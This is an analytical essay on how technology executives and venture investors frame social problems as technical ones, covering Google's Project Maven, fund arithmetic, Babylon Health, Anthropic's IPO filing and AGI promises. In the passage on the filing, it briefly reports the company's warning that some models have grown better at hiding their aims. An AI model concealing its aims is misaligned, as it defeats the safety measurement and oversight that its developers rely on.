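Business leaders have obvious reasons to describe their companies as a service to humanity, so their public statements may not reflect what they believe. Nachtwey and Seidl think most of the leaders are sincere. They mention that Astro Teller, who ran Google's laboratory for ambitious inventions, stormed out of a meeting with the makers of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* after telling them that his staff really were going to change the world. They also claim that the idea of serving humanity has consequences even if leaders don't believe it, because it legitimises companies, motivates employees and guides decisions.

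Promises to solve social problems can legitimise a company, making outsiders accept it. Uber won over some regulators by promising to improve safety and transport, and Nachtwey and Seidl think a general faith in such promises helps explain why governments regulated technology companies so late. The explanation is plausible, but they do not compare technology with other industries. The popularity of free services among voters and the companies' rapid growth might have delayed regulation just as long without such promises.

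Better evidence about motivation comes from a case in which employees turned the belief against their employer. Google had told its staff for years not to be evil, and many took the motto seriously enough to raise it in meetings. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees found out, several thousand signed a protest letter in 2018 and some resigned. One organiser said that many colleagues had never before considered that their values might differ from the leadership's. That June, Google's managers decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

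Nachtwey and Seidl conclude that the ideals that inspire loyalty to companies also constrain those companies, which suffer if they break them. In *Morality and the Idea of Progress in Silicon Valley*, the sociologist Eric Giannella argues almost the opposite, that the idea of progress "makes almost no demands upon us", since anyone who believes that new technology generally improves the world can stop asking whom a particular product hurts. His example is Brian Mayer, who booked tables at San Francisco restaurants under invented names and sold the reservations. Mayer admitted he had not thought much about the ethics, and asked whether it could be unethical if people paid willingly.

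The two views are compatible if the wording of the promise matters. "Progress" is too vague for any contract to violate, but under "don't be evil" employees can ask whether a particular contract is evil. Google's engineers were also hard to replace in 2018, which gave their objections weight. Those objections have constrained the company less since then. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge about weapons. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors.

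Finally, Nachtwey and Seidl argue that the belief guides decisions when nobody can calculate which option will be most profitable. Weber had compared ideas to railway switchmen, because ideas determine the track along which people pursue their interests. Google's leaders believed that information is good for people, so they invested in maps, books and news, some of which proved very profitable. Zuckerberg refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo in 2006 and later explained that a company could be "a steward of humanity". Nachtwey and Seidl think he would have sold if he had wanted only money. This inference is weak, because a purely greedy founder who was confident in the company would also have refused. Yahoo offered about $1 billion, and Facebook's parent company is now worth more than a thousand times that.

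### What users get out of it

Even if solutionism persuades founders and engineers, it may not explain why billions of users go along with them. Tilman Reitz and Susanne Draheim, in *Solutionismus, Transparenz oder kollektiver Narzissmus?*, make this objection to Nachtwey and Seidl's earlier paper (2017), which dealt only with prominent Californians. They also complain that it conflates two things a spirit of capitalism can do, since a belief may justify an arrangement without making anyone enthusiastic about it. The anthropologist David Graeber, for instance, described well-paid financial managers whose positions seemed legitimate but who privately thought their jobs were pointless.

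Reitz and Draheim observe that people might resent digital capitalism because companies constantly observe them, profit from their data, and use algorithms to make unexplained decisions about them. Solutionism makes these grievances worse, because every new solution requires more data. They suggest that companies therefore need other ways to win people over. One is the pleasure of self-exploration. Someone might wear a fitness tracker because she finds it interesting to know how she slept, even if she doesn't believe that it solves a social problem. Another is transparency, including the promise to make an algorithm's decisions understandable.

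Their evidence comes from a laboratory at a university in Hamburg, where Draheim and her colleagues worked on a mirror to show people their reflection alongside data about their bodies and moods. Others there studied companies introducing machine learning, and early results suggested that customers and rival groups of experts both wanted a story about how a decision was made. One laboratory's unfinished projects cannot show that self-exploration or transparency matters more than solutionism. But the criticism of the method is sound, and the 2020 paper addresses only part of it, because adding *Wired* and *Harvard Business Review* extends the study from billionaires to writers and managers but not to users.

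Programmers are somewhere between the two. Thaa, Ivanova, Nachtwey and colleagues have since studied how socially useful software workers think their work is, and what prevents them from doing work they consider useful.

### AI executives after ChatGPT

Nachtwey and Seidl's collection of leaders' statements ends in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, analyses what AI executives and their main investors have published since 2017. His "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology's superiority for solving complex social problems, and solutionism is one of its four components. He identified 19 people who control how companies fund, build and release AI, then analysed two texts by each of the seven who had written most about its effects on society. These seven include Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Pichai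 and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. A sentence that predicted prosperity for all mankind counted towards the doctrine, and one that proposed a law or some other non-technical remedy counted against it. He gave the more important codes double weight, adjusted for the length of the text and subtracted one total from the other. Andreessen's two texts scored extremely high, as did Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024), while Amodei's 2023 remarks at a government summit on AI safety scored heavily against the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. All but Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged some risk of AI, but each time the writer went on to justify the risk, play it down or offer more technology as the remedy.

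Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text. In 2020 Pichai argued in the *Financial Times* that governments should regulate AI, and by 2025 he was welcoming a "golden age of innovation". But two texts per person are too few to establish a change of mind, and Pérez-Urbina warns that the writers may have been addressing different audiences. He also chose the codes and weights himself, and some of his choices are debatable, such as counting a writer's mention of other people's criticism towards the writer's score for the doctrine.

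The old justification for profit is still used. In a 2022 book that Pérez-Urbina quotes, the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja and Kevin Maney write that investing for financial return and investing for positive impact "are now the same thing". But AI executives often don't mention profit. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of it. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Each describes a future without disease or poverty that seems to require a company like his own, so he does not need to argue that the company deserves its position.

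Barkett accepts the explanation an economist might give, that such essays keep valuations up and regulators calm, but thinks they also create the idea that the head of an AI company is a proper person to speak for humanity's future. That could be true, but it is a claim about what readers come to believe, and Barkett studied only the texts. His reading of Amodei is also hard to refute. Amodei wrote that he disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets, and Barkett treats this as a way of claiming a prophet's authority. By that reasoning, he would have reached the same conclusion if Amodei had boasted.

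Some promoters go further and treat solving problems as a duty. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Andreessen's manifesto, which calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped its development, "a form of murder". In Nachtwey and Seidl's material, solving problems justifies profit, whereas Andreessen uses it to argue that holding back AI is wrong.

### Has rivalry with China taken over?

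Since about 2023, executives and politicians have also argued for building AI quickly so that China doesn't get there first. If this had become the main justification, solutionism would be an outdated account of the industry. Nachtwey and Seidl could not have detected the change even if their study had run to the present, because none of the nine values in their study covers national power.

The best evidence on how the two arguments combine comes from Senate hearings on AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings held in 2023 and 2024. She found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values and leadership. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI tools might one day help with climate change and cancer,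 but that current systems could not. Senators tended to drop this qualification. At the second hearing, for example, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

In the same hearings, witnesses and senators mentioned China mainly to argue about rules. The head of a company that detects deepfakes warned against copying Chinese regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese systems would spread the values of the Communist Party. Leach did not count how often each idea came up, so her analysis cannot show which one dominated, but it does show that speakers readily used them together. Andreessen also combined them in his 2023 essay, which argued that AI would save the world and called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of all.

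Rivalry seems to matter most in debates about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies invoke national security to persuade governments not to adopt rules they otherwise might. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. The argument also influenced the Biden administration, which was more worried about AI's risks. According to a news report quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), senior officials said in private that keeping ahead of China mattered more than anything else. That work also contends that the race was largely a Western invention, and that the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and competing with one another. Chinese firms have since come within months of the American leaders, so there is now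 a real contest, whatever its origins, but it remains unclear whether lighter regulation would help to win it.

AI companies therefore now use competition with China, alongside problem-solving, to justify their work. They still cite cancer and climate change to explain what AI is for, but they cite China when someone proposes slowing it down. The rivalry can also give a company a reason to abandon its earlier ideals. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Employees who protested against Project Maven had appealed to Google's promise to do good. By 2025, its leaders were using a different idea of the good, democratic leadership in AI, to justify the kind of work those employees had refused.

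## What venture investors gain from the claim that technology is missing

A company that promises to solve social problems may win over its staff and some officials, but it also has to earn a return for its investors. Venture capitalists make money in an unusual way that gives them a reason to prefer some descriptions of a problem before anyone has checked whether those descriptions are right.

### The arithmetic of a fund

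The partners of a venture capital firm raise each fund from pension funds, insurers and other large investors, and usually have about ten years to return the money with a profit. They typically charge 2 to 3% a year for managing the money and keep around 20% of the profit (Kampmann, 2024, *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence*).

Take an invented fund of $500 million that aims to return three times its money. That is less greedy than it sounds, since money that triples in ten years grows by about 12% a year. Suppose the fund owns 15% of each of its companies when it sells. The companies must then be worth, in all:

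$500 million × 3 ÷ 0.15 = $10 billion

Suppose also that the fund backs 25 companies. If 15 fail, seven sell for $100 million each and two sell for $500 million each, those sales come to $1.7 billion, so the last company has to be worth $8.3 billion. Investors look for such companies, which they call "fund returners". They cannot tell beforehand which company it will be, so they have reason to reject any that could not grow that large, even one that would probably make a modest profit.

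Suppose a city's housing office takes months to send anyone to look at a damp flat. The city could hire more inspectors, but that would give venture investors nothing to invest in. A small firm could sort out the office's records for $1 million a year. If a buyer eventually paid $5 million for the firm, a venture fund with a 15% stake would get $750,000, one two-thousandth of the $1.5 billion it needs. Software sold to 2,000 cities at the same price would bring in $2 billion a year. At five times its revenue, the company would be worth $10 billion, and the fund's stake would be worth $1.5 billion.

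To sell the same software to 2,000 cities, though, the company has to assume that they all have much the same problem. One office may be short of inspectors, while another has plenty but answers to a council that sides with landlords. Investors stand to gain more from a description that leaves out such differences, whether or not the software would help tenants more than inspectors would.

A $50 million fund with the same aims as a $500 million fund needs companies worth only $1 billion, so it can invest in companies that address smaller problems. But its partners have a reason to want a bigger fund. At 2% a year, they would collect $100 million in fees over ten years from the $500 million fund and $10 million from the $50 million fund, even if every company failed.

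*Behind the Startup* (Shestakofsky, 2024) describes how this pressure reaches people inside a company. Shestakofsky spent 19 months at a San Francisco start-up he calls AllDone, an online marketplace for local services such as house cleaning and maths tutoring. He traced the pressure to investors, not to toxic leaders or runaway algorithms. Investors wanted AllDone to grow as quickly as possible because growth raised the value of their shares, and managers kept changing the product to achieve that growth. The software often could not keep up, so a large team of contractors in the Philippines did by hand some of the work that customers thought was automatic.

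Shestakofsky concludes that investors are setting the agenda for innovation. He studied one successful company, AllDone, and did not compare it with a similar company that had grown on its own earnings. AllDone was also not promising to end anything as large as poverty. His book is good evidence that investors influence how a company works from day to day, but weaker evidence about how companies describe social problems.

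### From a problem to a market

A company looking for investors usually estimates its "total addressable market", the revenue it would earn in a year if it won every possible customer. This estimate puts a monetary value on the problem the company wants to solve. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its market exceeded $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* that this is roughly the size of the US economy. Anthropic reportedly reached the figure by counting all the work that AI models could do, rather than what businesses spend on software. By this method, every job that is expensive or hard to fill counts as demand for AI.

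The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, took in $2.4 trillion last year, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed a $6 trillion market by counting journeys in every private car and on all public transport. Its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. Uber has still become a large and profitable company, so an inflated market estimate does not have to mean a bad investment.

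Valuing AI's market at the price of human labour can greatly overstate what AI companies would earn. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to check a contract, and several AI companies sell models that can do it equally well for $5. Clients save $495, but the AI company that gets the job earns only $5, so the lawyer's fee overstates its market a hundredfold. A statistic that investors like to quote also suggests a smaller market. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, and takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. If AI companies kept 2% of $30 trillion, they would share $600 billion a year, which would still be an enormous business but only a fiftieth of the advertised $30 trillion.

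Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that professional investors read such a figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products. He expected small investors to take it more literally. If he is right, critics who mock these figures may overestimate how much the figures influence the people who set the price of a private company.

### From a market to a price, and then to money

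In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argues that investors listen to such claims because they cannot calculate what something new will earn without a past record. They rely instead on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat as if they were true. These expectations need not be false, and the money invested may help make them come true. Companies therefore compete to make their own version of the future the credible one.

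Kampmann followed one of these stories until it collapsed. Between 2018 and 2022 he conducted 81 interviews with investors, doctors, civil servants and others about Babylon Health, which the former banker Ali Parsa had founded in London in 2013. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was short of doctors after years of tight budgets, and patients waited a long time to see one. Babylon offered video appointments and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested what to do. It told investors that the chatbot would take over part of the doctors' work and cut the cost per patient. Babylon thus presented a shortage with causes in public spending as a lack of automated diagnosis, a product that a company could sell in any country.

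In 2016 and 2017 investors put close to £70 million into Babylon, valuing it at $200 million. They included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind. In June 2018 Babylon announced at the Royal College of Physicians that its AI was as accurate as human doctors, based on sample questions from a medical exam. Many doctors and academics objected. A year later, new investors put in $380 million, about half of it from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. They valued the company at $2 billion, or 125 times its annual revenue of $16 million.

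The high price depended on investors expecting Babylon to gain a near-monopoly. One early backer told its own shareholders that the company with the most data would make the best diagnoses, which would attract more customers and so more data. But Babylon's engineers could not make the chatbot reliable just by giving it more data. Only about half of Babylon's NHS patients used it, and they saw human doctors more often than the company had expected. Babylon was worth $4.2 billion when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021. A year later its shares had fallen to 37 cents, and in August 2023 it went bankrupt.

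Beckert would expect a convincing story to attract money for a while, whatever the product can do. Kampmann, a Marxist, agrees but stresses that a company's valuation cannot stay out of line with its earnings forever. Babylon's story lasted about seven years, long enough for the company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and sign contracts with hospitals. But Kampmann chose a company that failed spectacularly, so his study shows how the process can go wrong, not how often it does.

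### Asking governments for help

The same promise helped Babylon with the British government. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, praised the chatbot in newspapers, in Parliament and at the company's headquarters. According to Kampmann, the medicines regulator let Babylon keep offering the chatbot despite its known faults, partly because officials believed such systems would inevitably improve. He bases this on interviews, and the regulator may have had other reasons to hesitate over a ban.

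Babylon also earned public money by running an NHS general practice in London from 2017. The state paid it about £155 per patient per year, and by December 2020 it had over 96,000 patients, mostly young and fairly healthy. Tower Hamlets, a poor part of London, lost more patients to Babylon than anywhere else, and their funding went with them. A practice that loses 500 patients loses about £77,500 a year at the average rate, while its older and sicker patients stay. The loss is somewhat smaller if those who leave are young, because the NHS adjusts funding for age. Critics who accuse a technology of displacing something better seldom have budget figures like these.

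Electricity and subsidies involve larger sums. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and urged the country to build 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year. Its arguments were mainly about economic growth and competition with China, so the link between a social problem and a public subsidy is less clear than in Babylon's case. Something similar may be happening with military budgets. Schwarz, in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture investors now significantly influence what armies buy and even how they fight.

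Andreessen's manifesto puts all the steps in one text. A contributor to Boston Review noted that Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which he co-founded, was an early investor in OpenAI. Andreessen begins by claiming that more technology can solve any "material problem." He pairs problems with inventions, such as darkness with electric light, pandemics with vaccines, and heat with air conditioning. He then declares that human wants, and therefore economic demand, are infinite, which makes the addressable market infinite. Finally, he names as an enemy the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a risky technology until they know more.

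Andreessen puts every problem on his list in the past tense except poverty: "We have a problem of poverty, so we invent technology to create abundance." He doesn't name an invention that would do this. The researchers who built the forerunner of the internet mainly wanted to share computers, not to cure isolation, as he claims. The US Defense Department paid for their work, and the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for much of the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution, which he credits with ending starvation. He makes a good case that technology has relieved a great deal of suffering, but a weak case that markets and investors always produced that technology.

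Andreessen Horowitz also acts on these views. In August 2025 it was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a set of political groups that opposes strict AI laws and started with more than $100 million. On the same web page as the manifesto, the firm warns that people who invest in its funds may lose everything, but it gives no similar warning about the manifesto's promises to humanity, which nobody can sue to enforce.

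### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published a prospectus in late October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. A prospectus is a useful source here because American law lets shareholders sue a company that misleads them in one, while executives can be much vaguer in speeches and essays.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Willison (2026) found the wording of that purpose in the company's incorporation papers. In 2021 the company undertook to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions replaced this with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version sets a target or a date. Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce the duty, so the rest of the public has no standing to sue over it. In a listed company,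 shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million to enforce it.

Anthropic described the dangers in much more detail. The risk section of its IPO filing has 69,800 words, about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*), while Meta's had 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work. Some models have also become better at hiding their aims, so the company may become less able to measure whether they are safe. Anthropic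 added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Chakravorti complains that Anthropic treats harms to other people mainly as risks to its own business, such as lawsuits or lost reputation. He reports that the company mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. He thinks it should publish a second document about risks to the public. His complaint is partly about the law, because a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares. The length of the risk section doesn't prove unusual honesty, since lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might later go wrong.

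Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same text played down the danger. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic disclosed more about catastrophe than an ordinary company would, but less than its own leaders have said elsewhere.

In early November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or open to cancellation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). In the amendment of 10 November, the total was $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

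| | What Anthropic committed to | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to humanity** | A general purpose, with no amount or date | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| **Risks** | A long account of what might go wrong | Shareholders, if the account misled them |
| **Computing** | $900.9 billion, by 2045 | Suppliers, under their contracts |

Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, which is less than the amount due. The company expects its revenue to keep growing, after an increase of about 45% in three months. It also had $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz, and on 19 November it raised about $81 billion more by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the Associated Press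 called this the largest initial public offering on record. The company's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading.

Even so, the cash and the new money together cover less than a third of Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments. Customers will have to pay for most of the rest. To pay its suppliers, Anthropic now needs a market close to the enormous one pitched to venture funds.

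Anthropic's legal duty to humanity does not obviously help investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because managers could one day put the public first. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, treated the company's governance as one of the least certain parts of its value. If the mission existed only to raise the share price, Anthropic could have promoted it without adopting the legal duty. But a reputation for responsibility attracts researchers and cautious corporate customers, and the founders may have judged that this outweighed the drawbacks for investors.

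### Interested claims that are true

Investors can profit from the claim that a technology is missing. That doesn't make the claim false, but it reduces how much a listener learns from hearing it. Suppose that 95% of founders with an enormous market say their market is enormous, and that 90% of founders without one say the same. A listener who thought the chances were even should move only from 50% to about 51% on hearing the claim. Because the claim is such weak evidence, the listener has to look at trials, costs and alternatives.

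Investors have funded technical fixes that worked. In 1976 the venture firm Kleiner Perkins put money into Genentech, a start-up that planned to make medicines with genetically altered bacteria. People with diabetes then relied on insulin from pigs and cows, and by 1982 they could buy human insulin made by Genentech's method. The investors did very well by funding a missing technology that addressed a real problem. But the new insulin did not ensure that everyone could afford the drug, and in 2021 about one in six American insulin users was rationing it to save money.

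Achaogen, another venture-backed company, set out to make antibiotics for infections that resist existing ones, a clear example of a missing technology. American regulators approved its drug in June 2018, and the company filed for bankruptcy the following April. Hospitals save new antibiotics for the worst cases, so they sell slowly even when they are badly needed. Investors had little reason to back similar companies. They may therefore decline to fund a technology that really is missing, yet put $380 million into a doubtful claim with a larger market, such as Babylon's.

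A stronger objection to the whole argument is that venture funds no longer supply most of the money for AI. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and paid for most of it from the profits of older businesses. Alphabet has a good reason to build AI even if AI never cures a disease, because a rival's chatbot could take customers from its search engine. Banks and bondholders also lend money for data centres. A bank that lends $100 million at 8% earns $8 million a year whether the borrower becomes worth $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it cares more about whether the data centre's tenant will pay the rent than about how large the AI market could become.

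*Why tech hype is rising*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly distinguishes venture capitalists, who need excitement to attract others, from institutions that manage people's savings and mostly want to keep them safe. Kampmann thinks this distinction has blurred. When interest rates were low after 2008, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and large corporations began buying shares in start-ups and adopted the venture capitalists' preference for very rapid growth. Saudi Arabia's stake in Babylon fits his account. His account does not fit the banks, or the technology giants that build for their own use, so the fund arithmetic explains an AI company's early years better than today's spending on data centres.

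### Would people make the claim without the investors?

Critics often go from saying that a description serves investors to saying that it exists because it serves them. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025), for instance, calls AI hype a structural part of an American technology industry dominated by venture capital. To show that a description exists because it serves investors, critics would need to compare it with what people would have said without those investors.

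People have treated social problems as technical ones without venture investors being involved. Alvin Weinberg described riots as a shortage of air conditioning, and the planners in Lesotho and the biologists of Saint-Brieuc redefined problems to suit public money and their own skills. People would plainly go on doing this if every venture fund closed, but investors might still determine which of these descriptions the public hears most.

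Venture investors can spread the claim that technology is missing by choosing whom to fund, without anybody lying. Imagine 1,000 people with ideas for improving housing, of whom 900 propose local repairs and 100 propose software for the whole world. If investors fund ten of the 100, all ten founders will sincerely say that technology is what housing lacks, and they will have the money to say it often. A study of the founders' motives, like Nachtwey and Seidl's work on the beliefs of technology leaders, would find that they were honest, but it would miss the 900 people who had no reason to seek venture capital or no chance of getting it.

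Researchers could test whether venture funding encourages the claim that technology is missing by comparing how the same founders described a problem in a grant application and, later, in a pitch to investors. They could also compare companies with non-profit organisations that work on the same problem, since a shared description would suggest that investors are not needed to explain it. A third option is to study the sudden fall in venture funding in 2022, when central banks raised interest rates. If claims about what technology could do for health or transport became more modest as funding fell, while hospitals and roads were no better than before, the funding had probably encouraged those claims. But ChatGPT appeared that November and gave people new reasons to change their minds about technology, so such a study would have to allow for that.

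Babylon provides a small piece of this evidence. When its chatbot failed to cut costs, the company adopted a new story, that an app could nudge people into staying healthy, rather than describing the NHS's problem differently. It took this story to the United States, where insurers would pay it a fixed sum for each patient and let it keep any savings, and it cancelled long-term contracts with NHS hospitals to save money. This may have been the company's only way to survive, and it cannot prove that investors inspired the original description. But the NHS was still short of doctors when Babylon turned away. An NHS patient had brought in about £155 a year, whereas the American contracts promised thousands of dollars.

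## The argument that general AI will solve social problems

Babylon promised investors a cure for one shortage in one industry. The heads of the largest AI companies promise to cure every shortage, because they expect general AI to design the devices that Weinberg had to find for each problem. Morozov calls this belief A.G.I.-ism. His objection is mostly about who would own the AI, which is a separate question from whether it could do what its builders expect.

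### What the builders expect

Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, 2024). He also wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (quoted in Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered about the essay's timing, since OpenAI was then raising more than $6 billion.

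Altman (2025) explained his reasoning further the following June in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that intelligence and energy, which he equated with ideas and the ability to make ideas happen, have long been the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He argued that with plenty of both (and "good governance"), people could in theory have anything else.

The most detailed version of this argument is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and runs as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which could mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human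 lifespan. He extends the forecast, with less confidence, to poverty and democracy.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all diseases within a decade. He calls the wider result "radical abundance". The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the industry, lists his remark among several it considers obviously overstated.

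None of these men sets out a formal argument, but together their statements suggest one:

1. Social problems persist mainly because people lack the intelligence to solve them.
2. AI will soon supply that intelligence cheaply.
3. Governments, firms and households will adopt the solutions that AI finds.
4. Building AI therefore deserves priority over other uses of the money.

### What they concede

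All three men admit that politics will decide a good deal. According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman warned in *The Intelligence Age* that if chips and energy stayed scarce, people might fight wars over AI and it might become a tool for the rich. He concluded that the world should produce more chips and energy. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he expected technology to keep improving average health and wealth, but wrote that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Hassabis told the *Guardian* that year that society would have to share the abundance fairly, and called this a political question.

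Amodei is less sure that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent things, because economies depend on people, and he cites corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace, since it could help dictators with propaganda and surveillance.

These admissions have become more prominent. Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about dangers. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes it as the follow-up to the earlier essay on benefits. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies, which include progressive taxation, were more worth reading than its warnings. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper with ideas such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Critics called the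 paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026). The same month, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" and that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone.

These caveats narrow the argument considerably. If equality, peace and honest government depend on politics, AI's promise is mainly limited to problems such as disease. Solving those would be an enormous benefit, but much less than a solution to social problems. Altman's parenthesis about good governance hides this difference, because poor countries often lack good governance.

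### Is intelligence what is missing?

Amodei suggests examining this argument in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and a cleverer researcher or official likewise achieves little if something else is holding up the work. Amodei lists five such obstacles: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans", such as legal requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments.

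Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and six for experiments and trials. If AI did the thinking 100 times faster, the project would still take 0.04 + 6 = 6.04 years, more than half the original time. Amodei answers that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time, and that AI might also shorten the experiments and trials, for instance by developing better laboratory models of disease. He adds that doctors generally do use good drugs once they have them. This is a reasonable case for optimism about medicine.

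Altman's case for spending on AI also rests on the claim that intelligence is what the world lacks. In *Three Observations* he says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense as an investment only if each gain is worth far more than the last. Altman says that it is, calling the value of steady gains in intelligence "super-exponential", and he sees no reason for investment to stop growing.

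A hypothetical model costs $10 billion and is worth $30 billion to the world, and the next step costs $100 billion. If that step makes the model 20 times as valuable, the world gets $600 billion. If it only doubles the value, the world gets $60 billion, which is $40 billion less than the step cost. Altman gives no evidence for the larger increase. An increase that large is plausible for problems that nobody knows how to solve, but implausible for problems where people know what to do and aren't doing it.

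American child poverty is a problem that people already knew how to reduce. In 2021 Congress increased the child tax credit and extended the full amount to parents with little or no income. Together with other pandemic payments, this helped reduce child poverty to 5.2%, the lowest on record by the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress let the increase expire at the end of the year, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. The senators who opposed an extension objected to its cost and to paying parents who did not work. A better estimate of how many parents would leave their jobs might have changed a vote or two, so more intelligence could have helped. But preventing the increase in poverty did not require a new idea or more energy.

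Alzheimer's disease is the opposite case. Governments, companies and patients all want to prevent it, but none of them knows how, so more intelligence is plainly part of what they need.

### The proofs of 2026

The claim that AI will supply intelligence has become much stronger this year. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

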